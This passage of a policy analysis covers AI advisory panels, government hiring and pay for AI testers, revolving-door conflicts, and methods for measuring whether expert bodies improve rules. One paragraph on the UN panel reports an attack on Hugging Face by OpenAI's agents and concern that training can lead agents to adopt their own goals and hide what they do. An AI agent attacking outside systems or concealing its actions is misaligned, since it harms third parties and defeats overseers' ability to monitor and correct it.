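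Legislators accepted much of the advice on disclosure but little of the advice on letting outsiders check what developers disclose. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

The report probably shaped the statute less than the table suggests. SB 1047 had already proposed published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 included the last of these before the experts published their draft. Their main contribution may have been to give a governor who had vetoed one safety bill a respectable reason to sign another. This effect on policy is real but has little to do with how many recommendations the legislature adopted.

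### Why the share adopted is a poor measure

A commission's supporters often cite the share of its recommendations that became law. Suppose two commissions each make 12 recommendations. Easy recommendations ask for something like a task force or a coordinator, while hard ones cost money or take power from somebody. The government adopts three quarters of the easy recommendations and a quarter of the hard ones, whichever commission proposes them. Two thirds of the easy ones it adopts would have happened anyway, but none of the hard ones would have.

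| | Commission A | Commission B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy recommendations adopted | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Hard recommendations adopted | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Share adopted | 58% | 42% |
| Adopted only because of the commission | 3 | 3 |

Commission A has a higher adoption rate than Commission B only because it recommended more changes that were easy to make. Each commission caused three changes, but two of B's were hard, compared with one of A's. If hard changes usually matter more, B did more good despite its lower adoption rate.

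The rate also doesn't measure whether the advice was right. A commission could score 100% by recommending what the minister had already announced, and adopting a bad recommendation would raise the score. Partial adoption makes the rate ambiguous too. SB 53 closely matches one of the five pieces of advice in the table but reflects all five at least in part, so 20% and 100% are both defensible figures.

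### The AI Act's Scientific Panel

Members of the panel that advises the AI Office can not only recommend but also formally warn the Office, which has the power to act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

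Members applied as individuals. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, from model evaluation and cyberattacks to measuring the computing power used in training. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area gets between one and three seats if it has suitable candidates, and at least four fifths of the members must come from those countries. Based on the nationalities the Commission lists, 49 of the 60 members come from them, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Americans, Canadians and Britons. The Commission filled almost all the seats it could give to outsiders, probably because so much of the work on frontier models happens elsewhere.

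During their two-year term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. An earlier draft would have excluded anyone with any conflict of interest, but the Commission narrowed the rule to require only independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The stricter rule would have kept out many of the people who know most about these models.

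The narrower rule allows recent employment. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Members must declare their current investments and any jobs, advisory roles or research support from the previous five years, including support for their institution. The Commission publishes the declarations, so outsiders can assess them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules on pay and voting. Members are paid only when they serve as rapporteur (lead author) or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. Otherwise they can claim only expenses. A member who spends a month on a warning the AI Office did not request is therefore not paid for that work, although giving unwelcome warnings is a large part of an independent panel's purpose.

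The formal warning is called a qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. It works as follows:

1. Members draft the alert, on their own initiative if they like, and set out the facts and their reasons.
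2. A majority of the whole panel, or 31 of 60, votes for it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
4. The office either uses its enforcement powers or closes the alert.

The panel may need a company's documents to make its case for an alert. With the backing of a third of the members, a rapporteur can request that the AI Office demand them, but only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in total, may read them. They might then have to persuade 28 colleagues to vote for an alert without showing them the best evidence. This restriction protects trade secrets, but all 60 members have signed confidentiality declarations, so the Commission could probably let more of them read the documents safely.

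The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The panel may also hesitate to embarrass the Commission, which appoints the members, decides whether to renew their terms and runs their secretariat through the AI Office and its own research centre.

The panel does not seem to have sent an alert yet, but its informal advice has already had some effect. On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor new models. Its members then contributed questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The question about models becoming harder to monitor may well have come from the panel. This was a good use of borrowed experts because it helped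 a small safety unit decide what to ask.

### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum, the AI Act's other new advisory body, represents interests as well as expertise. It has 174 members, whom the European Commission chose from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. The EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights have permanent seats, as do three standards bodies. The forum can advise on almost anything in the Act, including technical standards, but it has no equivalent of the qualified alert.

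ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that only 36 of the forum's members represent non-profit organisations. ECNL, a legal centre for civil society groups, has a seat on the forum and worries that it could become another lobbying channel for AI businesses. It also complains that the Commission took nine months after applications closed to select the members. By then the forum had missed the chance to advise on the Digital Omnibus.

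The forum improves on the expert group of 2018 by having separate co-chairs for commercial and non-commercial interests, so each side has someone to voice its disagreements in public. On 16 November, the members elected a co-chair from a Portuguese analytics company for commercial interests and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology for non-commercial interests, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The members have so far discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible first subjects. Companies know how these products work, while consumer and rights groups are more likely to hear from people the products have harmed.

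### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel serves 193 countries, most of which have no institute like AISI. Its 40 members were chosen from over 2,600 applicants and serve for three years. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members with the same nationality or employer. The panel reviews existing research on non-military AI and publishes an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Because the panel cannot tell governments which rules to adopt, it has no adoption rate to calculate.

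The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Newsday reported. Ukraine, which abstained, was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. American opposition could matter because most leading developers are American and the US government keeps many of its test results secret.

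The panel has worked much faster than OTA did. It first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, covering subjects from security and the economy to culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it issued a short brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The members concluded that basic security practices had been overlooked, but they were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A government with no AI specialists could not have produced such an assessment itself, but it gets this one free.

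Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A few donors pay for much of the world's AI safety research, and some of them also invested early in AI companies, so a panel of specialists could hardly avoid every such tie. The brief was also quite critical of how companies train their agents. But the UN requires members only to disclose their interests and, unlike the EU, does not require the disclosures to be published. Publishing them would cost the UN almost nothing and would let readers decide how much the ties matter.

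The panel's funding is also insecure. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. A secretariat coordinated by the UN's technology envoy provides practical help but does not direct the science, and no UN body has to approve the findings. Although the panel is described as "standing", the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue it, before the first members have finished their terms.

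## Hiring, paying and keeping technical staff

A government that wants to test a new model within days needs its own testers, because members of an advisory panel go back to their own jobs. It has to compete for those testers with the companies that build the models, which pay far more. Governments also lose candidates because of nationality rules, security checks and slow paperwork, and fixing these problems would cost less than raising pay.

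### From the advertisement to the first day

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff, requires EU citizenship, thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory command of another. The citizenship rule excludes a large share of the world's AI specialists. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface, quoted in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, called the pool of Europeans with AI skills "very small". Many of them have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Political pressure to balance 27 nationalities narrows the choice further.

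The AI Security Institute (AISI) may consider applicants of any nationality, but its July 2026 vacancy, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, requires a security clearance. Candidates should also normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, and the Canadian is two years short of that. There must be some room for exceptions, since a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard leads AISI's red team, but a candidate with another offer may not wait to find out whether she will get one. CAISI would probably be even harder to join, because US agencies rarely employ foreigners directly.

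A British engineer would meet these rules and reach the selection stage. Candidates for the AI Security Institute (AISI) post described in *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* send a CV and a short note, have a screening interview and complete a take-home exercise. They then have a technical interview, a behavioural interview and half an hour with senior leaders. Technology companies use a similar process, so AISI probably doesn't lose many candidates because of the interviews. It is more likely to lose them during the security check, because a company can let its new engineer start while AISI's is still waiting for clearance.

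The AI Office's procedure is slower and less certain. Candidates register in an EU recruitment database and fill in a separate form. When a post opens, officials search the forms for the best matches, who may have to sit a multiple-choice test, attend an interview or both. Passing does not guarantee an offer. The 2026 call, for posts spread over 2027, closed on 8 September, so a successful applicant might wait four to 15 months to start.

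Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait to be hired. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a count of the candidates lost at each step, so it is hard to say whether delay or pay drives more of them away. An agency could find out cheaply by asking everyone who withdraws why they did.

### What the offers are worth

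The AI Office figures below come from advertisements in 2025, and the AISI figures from the summer of 2026.

| Employer | Yearly pay | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, below senior leaders | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) | Nearly half of the top salary is an allowance that earns no pension |
| AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 | Staff pay little tax |
| US government, ordinary pay scale | Up to just under $200,000 | A few special schemes pay more |
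| Leading AI companies | Often $1 million or more, and occasionally hundreds of millions | Usually includes shares |

The two European offers are closer after tax than before it. An AISI engineer on £145,000 keeps roughly £89,000 after income tax and national insurance, or about $119,000. An AI Office recruit at the top of the advertised range would keep most of $120,000. The AI Office's difficulties are therefore probably due less to its top salary than to its citizenship rule and slow procedure, although AISI pays better in the middle of the range.

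A $1 million package at an AI company is about five times the most AISI can pay, and no finance ministry will approve a fivefold rise for engineers in their twenties. But a government needs only a few dozen people who will accept less. According to The Star, many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions to do what some of them call a "tour of duty".

AISI offers technical staff some things that are hard to get elsewhere. Its testers get early access to models from several companies, rather than from just one as they would at OpenAI. The advertisements also promise ample computing power, chances to publish and freedom from product deadlines. AISI cannot keep all of these promises by itself. When American companies withheld their new models in September 2026, its testers temporarily lost one of the main reasons to accept its salary.

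*Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The legal power to demand access, which the office gained in August, may help it recruit technical staff as well as enforce the rules.

### Getting round a pay ceiling

AISI's main solution is the technical allowance. At the highest advertised level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. AISI pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base salary alone, or about £21,600. The contribution on the full £145,000 would be about £42,000, so the arrangement also saves money. It doesn't compromise independence, because the government pays the whole salary. However, a lawyer or policy official on the same base salary earns about half as much as an engineer who receives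 the allowance. A regulator that needs the same skills but cannot pay the allowance may also lose its best people to AISI.

Other routes avoid the ceiling, the recruitment rules or both:

| Route | Risk to independence | Knowledge the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring, without the usual competition | Managers can favour people they know | As much as from any other employee |
| Fixed-term contract | Staff have to think early about their next employer | Mostly written work, unless they stay on |
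| Secondment (a loan of staff) from another public body | Low | Nearly all, though it moves to another office |
| Secondment from an AI company | High, since the company remains the employer | Little |
| University exchange | Depends on who funds the researcher's laboratory | Some, if the researcher keeps in touch |
| Contract with outside evaluators | Depends on their other clients | Reports and perhaps software, but few skills |

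CAISI looks for experts through ordinary federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and work with non-profits (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). It also has an office in San Francisco, so engineers there do not have to move to Washington. US agencies can borrow academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The university can keep paying their salary, which may be higher than the agency could offer.

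Secondments between public bodies seem the best option where possible. An analyst on loan from an intelligence agency already has a security clearance, and takes what she learns back to another part of the state. But few agencies have spare AI specialists to lend. Loans from developers are much riskier. Anthropic's offer in June 2026 to have its engineers work beside US evaluators is close to such a loan, and it could be very useful for learning how a model works. The government's own staff should still choose the tests and write up the results.

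The AI Office relies heavily on fixed-term contracts. Under the 2026 call, these last one year and can be extended to a maximum of six years in total. The office can therefore hire people without waiting for permanent posts, but even the best of them must leave when they reach that limit. If it fills all 40 posts, it will have to replace at least six or seven people a year on average, even if nobody leaves early.

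### The arithmetic of short stays

A team of constant size follows a simple rule:

*headcount = hires per year × average stay in years*

In a hypothetical example, a government has 60 technical staff who stay for three years on average, so it hires 20 people a year. Then an AI boom pushes up company salaries, and the average stay falls to 18 months. For simplicity, the example assumes that people are equally likely to leave at any point in their service.

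| | Average stay of three years | Average stay of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hires needed each year to keep 60 staff | 20 | 40 |
| Eventual headcount with 20 hires a year | 60 | 30 |
| Newcomers (under six months' service) in a team of 60 | About 9 | About 17 |
| Combined service of a team of 60 | 180 years | 90 years |

If the institute keeps hiring 20 people a year, it shrinks gradually towards 30 staff, with about 45 after one year and 38 after two. A minister who looks only at this year's headcount may therefore not see how bad the problem is. If the institute doubles its hiring instead, the headcount looks healthy, but the team loses half of its accumulated experience and its senior people spend more of their time interviewing and training.

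Slow recruitment makes the effects of turnover worse. If an office has money for 60 posts and takes six months to fill each vacancy, it will have about 51 people at work when the average stay is three years, and 45 when it is 18 months.

AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and passed 100 by mid-2026. It does not seem to publish how long they stay on average. If the average were two years, AISI would need about 50 technical hires a year to remain at 100, so it could have hired many more people than its net growth of ten.

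The advantage of short stays is that they bring in people who know how developers train their current models, knowledge that goes out of date quickly. A permanent staff that never changed would have to learn about new methods from published papers. But an institute also needs some people who remember how earlier tests went wrong, and they should probably maintain the test software and its records.

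### Delays in Brussels and dismissals in Washington

Petropoulos and Reddel wrote *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* in the AI Office's first months to object to the Commission's plan to fill the post of lead scientific adviser from its own staff. They doubted that the Commission already employed anyone suitable, and expected a weak choice to put off other scientists. Within three months of its founding, AISI had recruited people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. The US institute had hired Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

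Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024. About nine months later it was still empty, and so was the post of head of the safety unit. The AI Office attracted some strong candidates, including researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI, but at least two of its staff moved to AISI during 2025. Such moves hurt the office but keep the expertise in public service.

In the autumn of 2025 the AI Office planned to grow to about 160 staff by the end of the year, but it had 145 the following July. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more posts to enforce the AI Act and run the new EU sandbox. Announcements like these are a poor guide to staff numbers a year later.

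Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups complained to the Commission in May 2026 that the office's staffing did not match its tasks, The Next Web reported. The New York Times later found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The US government recruited more successfully before 2025. According to Lawfare, the Biden administration had hired 250 AI specialists across government through its "AI Talent Surge" by October 2024, and planned to hire more than 500 technical experts over the following year. But new federal employees typically spend a year on probation, when the government can dismiss them more easily. In February 2025, the Trump administration was reportedly about to dismiss around 500 probationary staff at NIST. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump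 administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, warned that this could be fatal for the AI Safety Institute, where most staff were still on probation.

The actual cuts were much smaller. In March the government dismissed 73 probationary staff at NIST, of whom 42 worked on the subsidy programme for computer chips. Axios (2025) reported that no technical staff were among them. According to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025), those 42 had joined under a law that let NIST recruit specialists in critical technologies. Such powers let a government hire experts quickly, but they do not stop an administration from dismissing them.

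Neither report shows that the AI institute lost any of its testers in these dismissals, and some accounts describe the February forecast as if it had come true. The threat could still have hurt retention and hiring, because engineers who read that they may lose their jobs next week will probably answer recruiters, and others will hesitate to apply.

The institute also lost three directors. Elizabeth Kelly, the first, left in February 2025 after a year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was director for four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. Fall still had no permanent replacement in November, according to ABC News.

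Frequent changes of director make it hard to promise recruits that their jobs will be the same in a year. But the technical staff seem to have stayed longer than the directors. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and Christiano was still there as head of AI safety.

### Shares, former employers and future ones

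Most people who know how frontier models work learned it at a company that sells them. Those who join government may still own shares in the company, have friends there and hold the view of what is reasonable that they formed there, and many will want to go back.

Shares are the easiest tie to deal with because the owner can sell them, but selling can be very expensive. It was for AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, who sold his stake in Anthropic. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Ignoring the effect of newly issued shares, a $10,000 stake would have grown to about $2.25 million. Hogarth said that, with a mortgage to pay, selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all", according to The Star.

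A wealthy investor may afford such a sacrifice, but an engineer whose savings are all in one company's shares might refuse the job. In the United States, it is a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, unless an exemption applies. Officials who have to sell assets can often defer the tax on their gains if they reinvest in government bonds or broad funds. Other governments could copy this tax deferral fairly cheaply, and it would remove one reason for candidates to turn down government jobs.

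Conflicts of interest from past employment are harder to resolve than those from shareholdings, which officials can sell. The usual remedy is recusal, where officials stay out of decisions about their former employer for a period, often a year. This works for a junior tester in a large team, but the head of a small centre that deals with only a handful of developers would have to stay out of much of the centre's most important work.

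The accounts of Burns's removal differ. MeriTalk cites The Washington Post's report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, citing sources familiar with the matter who said the Commerce Department chose Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. If the Post is right, the reason was probably hostility to Anthropic more than a general worry about conflicts of interest, because an administration worried about conflicts could have settled the terms of a recusal before offering Burns the job. The removal may discourage other Anthropic staff who were thinking of government work.

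Cooling-off rules restrict the work officials can do after leaving government. A former US official may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter that the official worked on personally and substantially, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. Britain can make departing officials wait before taking a job, or bar them from lobbying for up to two years. Former EU officials must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid jobs that conflict with its interests.

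These rules mainly target lobbying, which few testers do. A CAISI engineer who joined a developer's safety team a month after leaving and never contacted the government would probably not break the American rules. Yet she would know which test questions CAISI uses and which weaknesses it tends to miss. Confidentiality duties help, but the institute should also change its private test questions when someone leaves for a developer.

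Governments could instead bar departing testers from working for developers for, say, six months and pay them during that time. At AISI's top advertised salary, that would cost £72,500 per person, or £1.45 million a year if 20 people left annually. AISI could afford this, whereas a long unpaid ban would drive away the candidates it most wants.

Research on other agencies supports both sides of the argument about capture. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the main US securities regulator in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They found that lawyers who later joined law firms that defend companies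 against the regulator had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps because this showed off their skills.

Testers at AISI seem closer to the lawyers, because they impress a future employer by finding flaws, which the developer usually wants to hear about in private. An AI Office official who decides whether a company's promises are good enough to close a case is more like the patent examiner. The same hiring policy could therefore be safe at AISI and risky at the AI Office. Both studies also concern people who left government for industry, so they are weaker evidence about people who come from industry into government.

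There is little direct evidence on whether government staff hired from AI companies are lenient towards those companies. Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities AISI found in the documents published with their 2026 models. That counts against the idea of leniency, although the developers chose what to list.

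People who fear capture, however, can point to Kelly. The US institute agreed terms for testing Anthropic's models while she led it, and she is now the company's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. There is no sign that she treated Anthropic leniently, and OpenAI signed a similar agreement. A better test of capture would compare how harshly testers judge their former or future employers with how harshly they judge other developers. AISI and CAISI could run that comparison on their private reports if they record who worked on each one.

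## Whether these bodies improve policy, and how that can be measured

A government can hire excellent testers, keep them for years and still write poor rules. To find out whether the experts help, researchers have to define a good rule, measure how good the actual rules are and estimate how good they would have been without the experts. Researchers have come close to this for government purchasing and drug approval, where officials make thousands of similar decisions. AI regulators have made few decisions so far, so the same methods give much less certain answers.

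### What makes a rule good

Policy quality means how accurate, workable, proportionate and timely a rule is, whether or not industry likes it. The amount that officials later have to correct is a useful fifth measure, because it picks up mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. Suppose an authority requires software that recommends employees for promotion to make mistakes about equally often for men and women. Scorers could judge that rule as follows:

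| Quality | How to score it | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | List the factual claims behind the rule and check how many are true | A trivial claim counts as much as a central one |
| Technical workability | Have several testers apply the rule to the same product and compare their verdicts | Testers can agree perfectly on a pointless rule |
| Proportionality | Compare the cost of the rule with the harm it prevents, and with a cheaper alternative | The answer depends on how bad people think the harm is |
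| Speed | Count the days from the first finding to the decision | A hasty decision scores well |
| Later correction | Count the mistakes that officials have to fix afterwards | A regulator that never looks for mistakes has none to fix |

The workability test is probably the most useful of these for AI. If five testers apply a rule to the same promotion software and three pass it while two fail it, the rule is too vague, even if its aim is good. A government could run this test with a few weeks' work before the rule takes effect.

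Later corrections to a decision need more careful interpretation as a measure of its quality. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used them to judge drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA later had to add a serious warning to a drug's label, or the drug left the market for safety reasons, the paper treated this as a sign that the original decision had missed something. That is reasonable for drugs, which stay the same after approval, but AI keeps changing, so a rule that was right in 2024 may need revision in 2026 even if nobody made a mistake.

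The AI Act shows how hard it is to interpret a revision. The EU amended it in 2026, two years before it takes full effect, according to EPRS, so legislators can't have been fixing faults exposed by full enforcement. But the later sandbox deadline does seem to correct an unrealistic plan. The Regulatory Review notes that only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox running in May 2026. The Council gave the amendment final approval in late June, about five weeks before the old deadline, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

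Commentators disagree about what the revisions mean. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly gained time. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the law as a space for perpetual experimentation and learning, which would make frequent revision normal but the law somewhat less stable. A scorer should therefore count only mistakes that officials could have avoided with what people knew at the time, and list changes prompted by new facts separately.

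### Counting activity

Public bodies usually report the number of staff they have, reports they have published, and companies they have admitted or models they have tested. These numbers are easy to collect and auditors need them, but they measure only activity. By this count, an institute that tested 30 models without anybody acting on the results would be ten times as productive as one that tested three and prevented a dangerous release.

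Counts also influence how people work. Managers whose budget depends on the number of models tested will prefer short tests, and a sandbox team that has to report many participants will prefer easy products. A headcount is most useful as a warning of understaffing. The AI Office's safety unit may well be too small for its job, but doubling it would not guarantee better decisions.

The best-known international attempt to do better comes from the OECD. The scores in the OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2025* (2025) cover all 27 member states and the EU itself. They rate how governments consult the people a rule affects, assess its likely impact beforehand and evaluate it afterwards. Each score has four equally weighted parts:

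- Adoption: whether the law requires the practice, and how often officials follow it.
- Methodology: for example, which kinds of impact officials assess.
- Oversight: whether another body checks the work.
- Transparency: whether the public can see the results.

These practices matter because a government that never evaluates its rules will not learn which ones failed. But the indicators capture what Carpenter and colleagues call procedural quality, or how carefully officials worked, and leave out outcome quality, or whether errors or harm resulted. The OECD warns against reading its scores as a measure of regulatory quality. It asked governments for examples of their impact assessments but did not judge how good these were, so a ministry that copied a company's cost estimates into its assessment could score as well as one whose staff had checked the estimates.

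The indicators are even less informative about AI. They come from a survey about rule-making in general, so a new AI institute would barely affect a country's score. The latest answers describe January 2024, seven months before the AI Act entered into force. The OECD has since added questions about agile regulation, which is adaptable and meant for new technology, but it leaves the answers out of its composite scores, according to the *Reader's guide* to its survey of member countries. The survey also concentrates on laws prepared by the executive, which initiates fewer than half of all primary laws in Austria, France, Lithuania, Portugal and Romania.

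### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect score for a rule would not show that experts had improved it. To show that, a researcher must compare the rule with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the expert body. Nobody can observe this directly. Utah, for example, had an AI office in 2025, so its policy that year without one can only be estimated. Researchers have three practical ways to estimate a counterfactual.

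One is difference-in-differences, which Cornelli and colleagues used on British fintech firms. For sandboxes in several countries, the formula is:

*effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)*

Here *A* is the average score of countries that open a sandbox, *B* is the average score of countries that do not, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the sandboxes open. As with the fintech firms, the result is correct only if both groups' average scores would have changed by the same amount without the sandboxes.

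Process tracing uses memos, drafts and minutes to examine whether a particular finding influenced a particular decision. The researcher first works out what evidence there would be if it had. Some evidence is essential, namely that the finding came before the decision and reached the person who made it. Other evidence is distinctive, such as a law's use of an unusual phrase that had previously appeared only in the experts' report.

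The value of a trace depends on how much more likely it is to appear if the experts influenced the law than if they did not. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that experts shaped a particular law, and expects to find shared wording in 60% of cases where experts shaped the law and 10% of cases where they did not. Finding shared wording raises the probability to 86%. These percentages are partly guesswork, but writing them down lets other people challenge them. Process tracing can show that experts influenced a rule, but someone still has to judge whether the rule got better.

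A government could test whether AI specialists improve policy by giving 50 drafting teams the same task, such as writing a rule on reporting AI incidents, and letting a randomly chosen half consult specialists. Judges who did not know which teams had help would score the drafts. Random assignment matters because capable ministries tend to hire more experts, so simply comparing ministries that have more experts with those that have fewer would make the experts look more useful than they are.

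With fifty teams, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary). Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with the same probability would take about 126 teams. Judges might recognise the specialists' vocabulary, so an editor should rewrite all the drafts in one style before they are judged. Specialist judges may prefer the rules they would have written, so some judges should be inspectors or people who would have to comply. The biggest limitation is that an exercise leaves out the lobbying and bargaining that real rules go through.

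The European Commission's *Promoting policy experimentation in Europe* (2026) argues for such trials because theory and expert intuition can create wrong expectations about what will work. It recommends testing new approaches on a small scale, then expanding those that succeed and phasing out the rest. Governments could sensibly apply this advice to their expert bodies too.

### An example with 27 countries

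Researchers have a good opportunity to run a difference-in-differences study of the EU's sandboxes, because countries will open them on different dates before the 2 August 2027 deadline. The text of the AI Act is the same in every member state, so researchers can compare how well officials understand it, but not national versions of the law. For example, they could send the same set of, say, 50 questions about imaginary AI products to the responsible authority in each member state. A panel could then mark the answers out of 100 without knowing which country they came from.

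| Sandbox opens in | Countries | Score in January 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 6 | 52 | 60 | 66 |
| May | 6 | 50 | 53 | 60 |
| August | 15 | 46 | 49 | 52 |

In July the February group is 14 points ahead of the August group, but it was already six points ahead in January. The formula gives an effect of (66 − 52) − (52 − 46), or eight points, for the February group and (60 − 50) − (52 − 46), or four points, for the May group. The effect may be smaller for the May group because those officials have had less practice. The average effect for the 12 countries is six points.

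The choice of comparison group matters here, as it did for the fintech firms. Between April and July, the May group gains seven points and the February group gains six. Comparing the two would put the effect of opening a sandbox in May at one point instead of four, because the February group is still gaining from its own sandboxes. The comparison should use only countries that have not yet opened a sandbox.

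Luck also affects the scores. An authority's score can jump because it hired a good engineer, or fall because she left. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to sandboxes, the changes from January to July vary between countries with a standard deviation of eight points. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is then:

*8 × √(1/12 + 1/15) ≈ 3.1 points*

The 95% confidence interval around six points runs from slightly below zero to about 12. The sandboxes in this invented world work, yet the researchers could not quite rule out that they do nothing. If fewer countries open early, the study can detect only larger effects:

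| Countries that open early | Smallest effect the study would detect four times out of five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points |
| 3 | 14 points |
| 6 | 11 points |
| 12 | 9 points |

So a study of 27 countries can detect a large improvement but not a modest one. To detect an effect of three points reliably, the researchers would need more than 220 countries. They would do better to improve their data, for instance by asking more questions and surveying each authority several times. If this halved the standard deviation to four points, a study with 12 early countries could detect an effect of about 4.5 points.

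Rare events are too few to show whether sandboxes reduce them. Suppose each of the 12 early countries can expect one serious AI incident a year. By chance alone, their actual total for a year could easily be anywhere from six to 19, so nobody would be able to tell if the sandboxes had prevented a quarter of the incidents.

Adding more countries to the comparison would not solve every problem. An authority that opens a sandbox early may have done so because it had just hired a strong team, in which case its score would have risen faster anyway. Several surveys before the opening would help reveal this, but the February group in the example has only one. Countries without a sandbox also learn something from those that have one, since officials everywhere can read Spain's guides, so the comparison understates how useful sandboxes are.

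A shared set of exam questions would be a cheap way to start on the joint evaluation guidance that the Council has recommended. But somebody would need to run the first survey within weeks, before the sandboxes open, because once every country has a sandbox, there will be no countries without one to use for comparison.

### Evidence from purchasing offices

Researchers can detect smaller effects in agencies that make many similar decisions. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) covers 122,533 US federal contracts for services and public works from 2010 to 2015. It measures competence using an annual survey in which federal employees rate the overall quality of their unit's work.

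Employees at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated their agencies highest, yet those agencies had longer delays and larger overruns than the two rated lowest, probably because they buy more complicated things. Someone who simply compared the agencies would have wrongly concluded that competence hardly matters. Anyone who compares AISI with an ordinary regulator could make the same mistake, since the most skilled staff tend to get the hardest problems.

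Decarolis and colleagues avoided this problem by using deaths among fairly young, well-paid managers and other white-collar staff. An unexpected death disrupts an office but is unrelated to how difficult its contracts are. Economists call such an outside event an instrument. The researchers estimated that an increase in competence of one standard deviation cut delays by 23% and cost overruns by 29%, and roughly halved the number of renegotiations. If all 96 bureaus had matched a NASA research centre in the top tenth, overruns would have fallen by about $2.6 billion a year.

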